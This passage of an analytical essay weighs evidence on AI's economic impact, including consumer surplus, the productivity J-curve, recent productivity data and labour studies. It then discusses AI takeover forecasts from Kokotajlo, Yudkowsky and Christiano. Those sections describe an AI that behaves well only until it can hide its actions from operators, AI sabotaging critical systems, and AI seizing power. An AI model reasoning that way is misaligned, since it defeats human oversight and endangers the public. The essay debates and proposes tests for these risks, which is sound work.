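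*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, multiplies the median by the number of users and gets a total of only $16 billion. This correction is invalid because a total depends on the mean. The post's better objection is that about half of the respondents use AI for work. If AI helps an accountant finish more tax returns, GDP already includes the extra returns, so adding their value as a hidden benefit to consumers would count it twice.

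The stated values may also be too high for other reasons. Nobody in the survey had to go without AI, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. Respondents may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Imas describes an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A student might also demand $50 to give up ChatGPT mainly because her classmates would keep it. Adding up such answers overstates what the whole class would lose if nobody had it.

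The estimate also leaves out harms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention addiction and loss of expertise, and there is some evidence of lost expertise. In another experiment that Imas describes, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 50 percent on a test of it, compared with 67 percent for those who learned without AI. Other limitations make the estimate too low. The $500 limit cuts off the highest valuations. Going without AI for a year may also be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month, and respondents may forget about AI inside products such as search engines.

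Even if the estimate is right, the effect is modest. A surplus of $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of American GDP. It grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, so counting it as output would have added roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth. That is a lot for a consumer product only a few years old, but far less than would be expected from a new industrial revolution.

A larger claim would need evidence about people's lives that doesn't depend on what they say AI is worth. An experiment could pay people to give up AI and then compare their health, grades or savings with those of people who kept it. Medicine has some evidence of this kind. Imas summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening found 338 cancers in the group with AI and 262 in the group without it, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings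 with AI. If statisticians valued a public hospital's output by what it spends, this improvement could reduce GDP.

Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research will give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life. That would be transformative whatever happened to GDP, and it would be easy to detect because death rates would fall.

### Investment that doesn't count as output

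Companies may also be producing something valuable that national accounts leave out. Suppose 100 people at an insurance company produce services worth $10 million a year. The company takes five of them off their usual work to redesign how it handles claims with AI, and its output falls to $9.5 million. Statisticians would have counted an office built by the five as output, but they don't count a better way of handling claims, so the company's measured productivity falls by 5 percent.

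The error later reverses. The five people return to their old jobs, and the new process helps the company produce $10.6 million. Statisticians attribute the whole increase to higher productivity because they don't measure the process as an input. But part of the increase is a return on the earlier investment, just as part of a factory's output is a return on its machines.

Measured productivity therefore first falls below true productivity and later grows faster than it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. They find that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would raise American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a gap of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about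 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The earlier version also found that AI's effect on the figures was small but growing.

Syverson (2026) adds that the period of understatement can last well over a decade, so slow measured growth doesn't rule out real gains from AI. But the hidden spending is an investment only if it produces something useful. If the insurance company's new process fails and the company goes back to the old one, the five people produced nothing of value and the official figures were right. Nobody can be sure during the year of the redesign whether the new process will work.

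The claim therefore needs evidence that companies that reorganised early later did better than similar companies that didn't. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, they find that adopting AI first lowered productivity and later raised it. However, they attribute the initial fall to costly adjustment and not just to mismeasurement. Companies shed workers and accumulated half-finished goods, which are a real cost rather than an unmeasured benefit. Early adopters that survived the initial losses grew faster on average, but this comparison leaves out those that failed, so it may make adoption look better than it was for everyone who tried it.

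### The productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

Two of the three economists who proposed the J-curve disagree about whether the American economy has passed the bottom of it. Syverson thinks it is too early to say. Brynjolfsson says the economy is moving from investment into a "harvest phase", and puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports this and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

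The 2025 figure has changed since then. In March 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour grew 2.8 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the bureau's revised annual figures as 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 3.6 percent in its headline is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace.

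Over a longer period, productivity growth has clearly risen, averaging 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Syverson calculates that an increase of this size would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after ten years. Growth is still well below the rate of nearly 3 percent a year during the boom of 1995 to 2004.

The timing doesn't fit very well with AI being the original cause. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small, and points out that Americans had begun starting more businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also think most of the pickup comes from causes that predate generative AI. Growth also fell from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, while AI use was rising,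 though single years are too noisy to prove much.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, offers a different explanation for rising US productivity. In 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. They have since let hours fall without producing less, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Luck finds that the industries that kept the most surplus workers later cut back the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicts either the cuts or faster productivity growth.

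He also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) adds that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from low-productivity jobs in farming and construction. Their departure raises average productivity even if none of the remaining workers becomes more productive.

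Luck provides strong evidence against a large effect by 2024, but his industry data stop there. Syverson compares industries up to 2025 and finds that productivity picked up somewhat more in those that use more AI, though the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, where productivity picked up a lot despite little AI use, makes the relationship more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is risky.

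Luck also allows that investment in intangible capital, such as new business processes, may be badly mismeasured, as the J-curve implies. A supporter of the J-curve can therefore attribute weak productivity figures to firms still making these investments, and strong figures to the returns on them. To tell these phases apart, researchers need to measure directly how much firms spend on training and reorganisation, and check whether the firms that spent more benefited later.

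Imas reports that Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, now agrees with Brynjolfsson that the growth figures already include a gain from AI. According to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, an article on Federal Reserve research, AI has so far added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth, and American workers use AI in just under 6 percent of their working hours. If AI makes them 15 percent more productive during those hours, output per hour rises by about 0.9 percent in total, or 0.3 percent a year over three years. An effect of this size is plausible and hard to distinguish from the other causes of growth.

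Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The terms are in geekway's post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent so far, so Brynjolfsson would still win if it fell to about 1 percent for the rest of the decade. But AI is not part of the bet's terms, and he could win because of the pandemic.

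### Tasks, firms and jobs

AI's effects are easiest to see in single tasks, where researchers can compare people who use it with people who don't. The table lists several such results alongside results for whole firms and occupations. Imas describes all of these studies except the survey of executives in four countries, which comes from Klement's *High hopes* (2026). The survey of American executives comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

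| Level | Who took part | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | 5,172 customer-support agents | 14 to 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Task | 758 consultants, on tasks within AI's abilities | 25% faster, with better work |
| Task | The same consultants, on a task beyond its abilities | 19 percentage points worse |
| Task | 16 experienced programmers | 19% slower |
| Firm | 640 small businesses in Kenya | No significant average effect on revenue or profit |
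| Firm | Nearly 750 American executives | Productivity gains of about 0.4 to 0.8% in 2025, depending on the industry |
| Firm | More than 6,000 executives in four countries | Productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years |
| Occupation | 25,000 Danish workers in exposed jobs | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years |

Many of these people used AI tools that are now out of date, so the results probably understate what current tools can do in a task. The results also don't show how much of the gain would reach the wider economy. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for a colleague to review it. Researchers also tend to study tasks that suit AI, and they often train people to use it, while many employers don't. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across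 the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

AI adoption is growing, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. On one question in the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Using the same survey, Syverson finds that adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

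There is less evidence about profits. Klement recalls an MIT report from 2025 in which 95 percent of businesses had earned nothing from AI. The Kenyan experiment gave business owners an AI adviser for five months, and the average effect was roughly zero. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15 percent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse. An average near zero can therefore hide large effects on individual firms, though these don't add up to a large overall benefit.

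Executives expect much larger gains in the future. Those in Klement's four countries expect 1.4 percent over the next three years, and the American executives expect their gains roughly to double in 2026. The American executives also think AI has already helped their firms more than their revenue shows. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the revenue may come later, which would fit the J-curve. Or the executives may be wrong, like the programmers who thought they had become faster. Revenue over the next few years should help show which explanation is right.

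The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers was stable. In an August 2026 update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they estimated that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2 percent of all workers, a 16 percent fall removes only about 0.3 percent of total employment, so a serious problem for new graduates could be almost invisible in the national figures.

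AI may not be the main cause. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, cite a study led by Morgan Frank, which found that hiring for these entry-level jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT came out. The Danish researchers found no change in hiring of young workers at firms that encouraged the use of chatbots. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes that AI may be partly responsible for graduates' difficulties but probably has little effect on employment overall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Employers' records of which tasks they gave to AI and whom they then stopped hiring would be better evidence than comparisons between occupations.

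### Growth that would otherwise have slowed

Even accurate statistics could fail to show a large effect of AI. In Jones's "business as usual" scenario, which he calls pessimistic but possible, AI only keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer. If growth would have fallen to 1 percent without AI, then after thirty years at 2 percent people would be 34 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, but a graph of American income would just continue in the same straight line.

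Nobody can observe the economy without AI, so the argument depends on an independent reason to think growth would have slowed without it. Productivity growth roughly halved after the boom that ended in 2004, and new ideas may be getting harder to find, as Jones and Tonetti assume. Both points make a slowdown plausible, but neither shows how large it would have been or that AI prevented it.

One way to estimate growth without AI is to use a forecast from before the technology spread. Furman finds that American productivity is now 2.2 percent higher than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast in January 2020. Over six years, that is a little under 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. The forecast left out ChatGPT, but it also left out the pandemic, remote work and the wave of new businesses, so the difference doesn't measure AI's effect. Such comparisons will be harder to make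 in future because, according to CSIS, the CBO's February 2026 forecast already includes a productivity gain from AI.

Researchers could instead compare industries or countries that adopt AI early with similar ones that adopt it late. If early adopters keep growing by 2 percent while late adopters slow to 1 percent, AI may be responsible for the difference. The data are hardly good enough for this yet. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, point out that the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Their main estimate links AI to higher productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. These comparisons would also miss discoveries that help everyone, such as a new battery that late adopters can buy as easily as early ones.

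Historians and engineers could estimate how much longer each discovery would have taken without AI, and economists could estimate the value of having it sooner. Adding up these estimates could overstate the total effect. If five technologies are each credited with one percentage point of today's 2 percent annual growth, the economy would have shrunk by 3 percent a year without them, which is implausible.

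They would also have to consider what people would have done with the same resources. AI has attracted a lot of money and many talented researchers, some of whom would otherwise have worked on medicines or cheaper energy. Without AI, growth might therefore have slowed less than Jones's scenario implies, and AI's contribution would be smaller than the value of everything people make with it.

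## Large consequences that build up out of public view

Growth would also look ordinary if a few companies or governments had AI systems that could soon cause large changes but hadn't yet. The statistics would be accurate, because AI would have changed the economy only a little so far.

The argument that this could happen has three premises:

- A few organisations can develop AI with decisive capabilities, such as the ability to take over a government, before anyone else has them.
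- The wider economy takes years to put new capabilities to use.
- Someone, or the AI itself, could use a decisive capability much faster than that.

If all of these are true, growth figures may give no warning. Slow adoption alone would only postpone AI's effects.

### Why growth might speed up too late

Kokotajlo set out the argument in detail in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), several years before *AI 2027*. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen on the day a laboratory deploys a dangerous system, but he thinks people will probably lose influence gradually over a longer period.

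The point of no return and faster growth would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. Suppose that AI able to transform the economy exists in 2030, and that companies need six years to adopt it on a large scale. AI able to seize political power exists in 2033 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and growth speeds up in 2036, although the economically useful AI came first. Growth figures give a warning only if:

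year of useful AI + years to adopt it < year of dangerous AI + years to use it

AI may help someone seize power sooner than it speeds up economic growth, partly because new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run can't replace an ordinary accountant, but a political faction might still find it worth the money as an adviser. To speed up growth, companies also have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing power can take less time, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

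An AI system whose safety training had failed might not have to fight anyone. It would only need to convince the authorities that the training had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already. Kokotajlo also imagines a cold war in which governments keep most of the best AI research off the market, and persuasion tools that damage public debate so badly that society can no longer deal with the risks.

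He is less convincing when he writes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether even a full nuclear war would permanently ruin civilisation.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. World output was therefore a poor guide to who was gaining power. But the people of Mexico knew they had been conquered, so the precedent doesn't show that a transfer of power can stay hidden. Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

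One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should speed up at least a little before the danger arrives. Kokotajlo replies that growth will speed up only once AI has automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent. By then, AI may also be able to cause a point of no return. This is plausible, but it shows only that the danger might come first. Kokotajlo concedes that the danger might also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it.

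Kokotajlo later took a stronger position in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He says that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI comes from such scenarios. Another commenter with a similar view gave about an 80 percent chance that language models would *not* push annual growth above 20 percent within ten years, and about the same chance that AI persuasion would cause real trouble in that time, for example by influencing major political outcomes.

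Other signs could also appear while growth is still ordinary. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30, but everyone is already alarmed because weaker AI has been very profitable and has caused smaller accidents. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than GDP.

### Yudkowsky's forecast

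Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a published chat log in which two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argue about the years before superintelligence. Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to grow by about 5 percent a year until the day when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The 5 percent is a rough figure, since the world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, but he means that output will stay on its trend until AI kills everyone.

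Yudkowsky expects this partly because something other than technology often limits economic growth. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval still takes months. Governments could already raise output a lot by allowing more immigration and housebuilding, but mostly don't. He expects them to obstruct AI in the same way, so a system would have to be able to get around bureaucracies before it could transform the economy. He thinks a system that capable would already be extremely dangerous.

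Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale. It might differ only slightly from its predecessors. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a threshold similar to that of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with an average of 0.999 dies away to almost nothing, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

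An AI crosses another threshold when it becomes certain that it can hide everything it is doing. If it can hide only 95 percent, its operators would probably catch it misbehaving, which gives it a reason to behave well. A small improvement in ability could remove that reason and abruptly change its behaviour, after its earlier good behaviour had reassured people.

These examples show that gradual progress can have sudden effects, but not that AI research has a threshold of this kind or how quickly developers would cross it. If AI took five years to go from the equivalent of 0.999 to 1.001, companies could do a lot with the systems developed in the meantime.

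### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano thinks weaker AI will transform the economy before superintelligence exists. He argued this in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky goes through in the chat log. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the successor to Robin Hanson, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008.

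He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse version with almost as large an effect. Investors have a strong incentive to fund that earlier version. If a company is about to spend a certain sum on AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on less capable AI that would still have transformed the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

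To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, it takes more than 23 years. People in this debate call the outcome he predicts a "slow takeoff" and the alternative a "fast takeoff", though a slow takeoff implies large economic effects before superintelligence.

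Even steady progress might not pass this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that if AI starts as a small share of the economy and grows rapidly, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. A comment on that post, apparently by Christiano, models total output as human output plus AI output, with AI output tripling every year. The table shows growth in this model and in a version where AI output grows tenfold every year, assuming human output grows by 3 percent.

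| Year | Growth if AI output triples each year | Growth if AI output grows tenfold each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years before the first doubling year | 6% | 3% |
| Three years before | 11% | 3% |
| Two years before | 24% | 4% |
| One year before | 53% | 14% |
| First year in which output doubles | About 100% | About 100% |

With tripling, output more than doubles in the four years before the first doubling year, so Christiano's prediction comes true. With tenfold growth, output rises by only 26 percent over the same period, so the prediction fails. An economist in the tenfold case would see at most one very unusual year before the doubling, and would probably attribute the 4 percent growth of the year before that to an upswing in the business cycle.

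People and AI could also produce more together than the simple sum implies. AI might do hour-long tasks while people manage projects that take months. The commenter argues that this would spread AI's effects over more years and make a slow takeoff more likely. Another reader of the post expects people to add so little that the sum is about right.

Yudkowsky argues that a nearly finished technology need not have nearly the same effect as the finished one. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they don't get 10 percent of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make useful AI at every stage. That seems a good answer for products that companies can sell immediately,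 but not for products that regulators or customers hold back.

Christiano thinks, according to Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, that AI will shorten product development so much that companies can deploy a system and speed up growth in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. Yudkowsky accepts that a company might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, but he doesn't think it would double world output.

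Christiano is far from certain about his prediction. He writes in the comment that he originally gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance and now gives it 40 to 50 percent. Almost all of that probability is on worlds that narrowly miss the test, and he gives less than 10 percent to more abrupt leaps in AI's abilities. The test therefore makes his move toward Yudkowsky look larger than it is. If world output doubled in five years and then in one, Christiano would be wrong by the wording of the test, but the world would look much more like his forecast than Yudkowsky's.

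The test is also awkward to apply to Yudkowsky's scenario. He would count an AI consuming the solar system as a doubling of output. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the GDP framing works only if someone can put a dollar value on what AIs build for their own purposes after wiping out humanity.

### What they predict for the years before

| | World growth shortly before the change | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
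| Yudkowsky | On trend | Impressive prototypes and some profitable products, but no adequate response from governments |
| Christiano | Fast enough to double output in four years | AI adds trillions of dollars of value, and most people are already alarmed |
| Kokotajlo | Probably ordinary, though it could be fast | Anything from widespread alarm to few clear warnings |

Ordinary growth today doesn't strongly favour any of these views. Christiano predicted fast growth before the final acceleration, but not at every earlier date. If transformative AI is ten years away, his view also allows for several more years of ordinary growth statistics.

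AI revenue can provide earlier evidence. Suppose a fast takeoff would be equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion in yearly AI revenue. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six steps have passed, so only a third of the possible fast takeoffs remain. That should triple the odds of a slow takeoff, if slow takeoffs always involve revenue above $10 trillion. But someone who thinks the dangerous systems will use a method nobody has invented yet can object that today's revenue comes from a different technology.

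The two men did find one question on which their forecasts differed. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 4 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least four, but it is weak evidence about growth because Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

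### Breaking one link

An AI system could cause a disaster before it speeds up growth, even if it isn't superintelligent. Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its dangers sooner, because the economy needs nearly all of them automated to grow much faster, whereas an attacker may need to break only one. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he describes catastrophic risk as less discussed but very important.

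Suppose that a payment network depends on twenty essential steps, and that an AI system has a 10 percent chance of being good enough at each one to run it or to sabotage it. If the chances are independent, the system almost certainly can't run the whole network, since that has a probability of 0.1²⁰. But the chance that it can sabotage at least one step is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

Even if the chance for each step rises to 90 percent, the system has only a 12 percent chance of being able to run all twenty, so the danger could arrive long before the full benefit.

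The main objection is that an attack has weak links too, since every step has to work. An attacker might have to find a flaw, get into the network, avoid detection and stop the staff from restoring the service. An AI system with a 10 percent chance of success at each step would complete all four about once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants to misuse a virology lab also has to do difficult physical work, which software can't do alone. Defenders can use AI to find flaws first, and they can keep backups so that one failure doesn't stop everything.

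This objection weakens Jones's argument most for systems with good backups. It is weaker where the whole world depends on one supplier, as it does on ASML for the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. Attackers can also do the steps that AI can't, as workers do in a company. Jones's scenario involves a person misusing AI, so the risk depends on how much AI adds to what such a person can already do.

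How long the dangerous period lasts depends on how quickly the economic bottlenecks disappear. If Bayesian Investor is right that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, AI's benefits could follow soon after its dangers. If the bottlenecks last as long as Jones expects, growth could stay close to 2 percent for decades while AI is capable of serious harm.

### Losing influence while the economy does well

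A large change could also build up without an attack or a secret project. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies through many small decisions to rely on AI, even if no AI system seeks power.

The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even when they have no formal say, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, institutions lose a reason to serve people. Culture could change in a similar way if AI produces most of what people read and watch and becomes their main source of advice.

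For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to care whether people can work. If it later got most of its revenue from data centres, a general strike would hardly affect its budget. AI companies could use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation. Each step might look sensible, and household incomes might even rise throughout.

GDP would mislead people differently under gradual disempowerment than in Yudkowsky's scenario. Growth could be excellent, and people might take it as proof that things were going well. But only the early stages of gradual disempowerment are consistent with expecting modest effects from AI. Once AI did most of the work, employment or workers' share of income would probably fall, and ordinary statistics would show it.

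The most serious objection is that people could keep control without being needed as workers. They would still own companies and vote. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask the systems to protect human influence and to warn them when it was shrinking. Retired people already have considerable political power in many democracies.

However, retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and property and voting rights depend on institutions that enforce them. Competition could also make it hard to slow down, because a country that kept people in charge of decisions that AI could make faster and better might fall behind others that didn't. The combined result could then be one that hardly anyone wanted, even if every AI system served its own user well. The objection is strongest if people can coordinate to set limits, and it offers little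 reassurance to anyone who owns few assets and lives in a country without fair elections.

### Inside the laboratories

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI's role inside a leading company can change a lot within months. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

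This change couldn't have shown up in national statistics. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 researchers who each produce work worth $1 million a year. That is $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of American GDP. Even if AI doubled their output overnight, the effect on growth would be far too small to notice.

Anthropic also reports that it has found no sustained doubling of progress, which fits the 26 percent figure. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work. The figures therefore support the claim that important changes can happen inside one company first, but don't show a runaway acceleration of research there.

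They also aren't secret, since Anthropic published them within about a month. Companies have sometimes taken longer to disclose incidents. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had just disclosed security incidents from tests dating back to April. In another case that month, the affected company disclosed an incident within days, but OpenAI took roughly a week to find that its own AI agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Detailed accounts came out about six weeks after the incident.

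These delays are long enough to hide a dangerous capability for a few months, but not for the years that slow economic adoption can take. They matter most if AI could cause irreversible harm within weeks, as Yudkowsky expects. The delays that outsiders can measure may also be shorter than is typical, because they exclude incidents that companies never disclose.

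## What would count against holding both expectations

All four readings of the combined view are compatible with years of ordinary growth. A critic can therefore object that nothing would count against the view, because its holder can say her modest forecast was right if the statistics show little change and her transformative forecast was right if AI causes an upheaval.

### What quiet statistics show

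The objection would be fair if she took every result as support for the whole view. But she holds probabilities, and Bayes' rule tells her how to change them. Suppose she thinks a late transformation and no transformation are equally likely. She gives quiet statistics next year a probability of 0.90 if a transformation is coming and 0.95 if it isn't. If the statistics are quiet, her probability of transformation becomes:

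0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.486, or about 49 percent

Quiet statistics are slightly less likely if transformation is coming, so they count slightly against it, lowering her probability from 50 to 48.6 percent. An upheaval would raise it to 66.7 percent. She expects quiet statistics with a probability of 92.5 percent, and the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her original 50 percent (0.925 × 48.6 + 0.075 × 66.7 ≈ 50). Anyone who would become more confident after an upheaval must therefore become slightly less confident without one.

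The small reductions can add up. If she gave the same two probabilities for each of the next ten years, ten quiet years would lower her estimate to 37 percent. Her estimate would fall less if one quiet year made another nearly certain under both hypotheses.

A dated prediction is a stronger test because its probability differs more between the hypotheses. For example, someone who holds both expectations could divide transformation into early and late, then test whether annual growth stays below 10 percent through 2040.

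| Hypothesis | Probability now | Chance that growth stays below 10% | Probability after it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformation by 2040 | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Transformation after 2040 | 20% | 99% | 28% |
| No transformation | 50% | 99% | 70% |

Her total probability of transformation falls from 50 to 30 percent. The late version becomes more likely, so she can legitimately say "it will come later" after a quiet period. But she can't keep her total at 50 by moving the whole 30 percent from earlier dates to later ones.

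In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, which means by late 2035. The *AI 2027* team thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive by then. Suppose an undecided reader gives strong AGI by 2035 a 60 percent chance if that team is right and a 2 percent chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are. If it doesn't arrive, her confidence in the *AI 2027* picture should fall from 50 to 29 percent.

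A disagreement about more ordinary tasks can be tested by the same date. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to stop failing at chores such as booking a flight, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take much longer.

### A test for each reading

Each reading of the combined view has to be tested against its own evidence. The thresholds and dates below are illustrative, but a forecaster who wrote down similar ones could no longer claim every outcome as a success.

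| Reading | Measure and date | Would raise the transformative forecast | Would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small soon, large later | Share of American working hours in which people use AI, end of 2032 | Above 25%, with the heaviest users becoming more productive | Below 10%, or heavy use without gains |
| Small in most scenarios, large in a few | Who directs research at leading AI companies, end of 2030 | Outside checks find AI running most projects from question to result | People still choose and correct most of the work |
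| Large but missing from the statistics | Health, grades and savings of people paid to give up AI for a year, end of 2030 | They do clearly worse than people who kept it | No difference |
| Large but hidden until late | Outside tests of whether AI can attack vital systems or escape its operators' control, each year to 2030 | Success against strong defences | Defences keep working as models improve |

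Evidence that weakens one claim may not affect another. If people who gave up AI did just as well without it, the case for unmeasured benefits would weaken, but the risk of an attack on a power grid would not change. If the two expectations are forecasts for different scenarios, evidence that AI directs research would move the forecaster towards her forecast for the scenario in which it does, which she should already have stated.

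The tests for hidden effects work only if someone publishes the results. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that confidential reporting to a government body would be enough. The useful indicators are still changing, so interpreting them takes open scientific discussion. A small agency short of technical staff also might not raise the alarm quickly or credibly.

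The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors economic signs of transformation by comparing each of twelve American measures with a range simulated from data up to 2019. As of July 1, 2026, the lab found "strong evidence" of transformation in two measures and mild evidence in four. The other six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall.

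The two strong ratings are poor evidence of transformation. They go to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were rising long before generative AI and would probably have kept rising without AI. The lab centres its simulated range on each measure's 2010 level and deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence.

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that an approaching "economic singularity" would raise the ratio of capital to output. The lab leaves this ratio out of its indicators because it might rise early in a transformation and fall later. If either a rise or a fall can count as a sign of transformation, the ratio can't be used to test for one.

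### What interest rates should reveal

Investors stand to lose money if they are wrong about the future, so their prices might give an earlier test than the statistics. The most direct evidence comes from real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the simplest standard model, the Ramsey rule links them to expected growth:

r = ρ + g / σ

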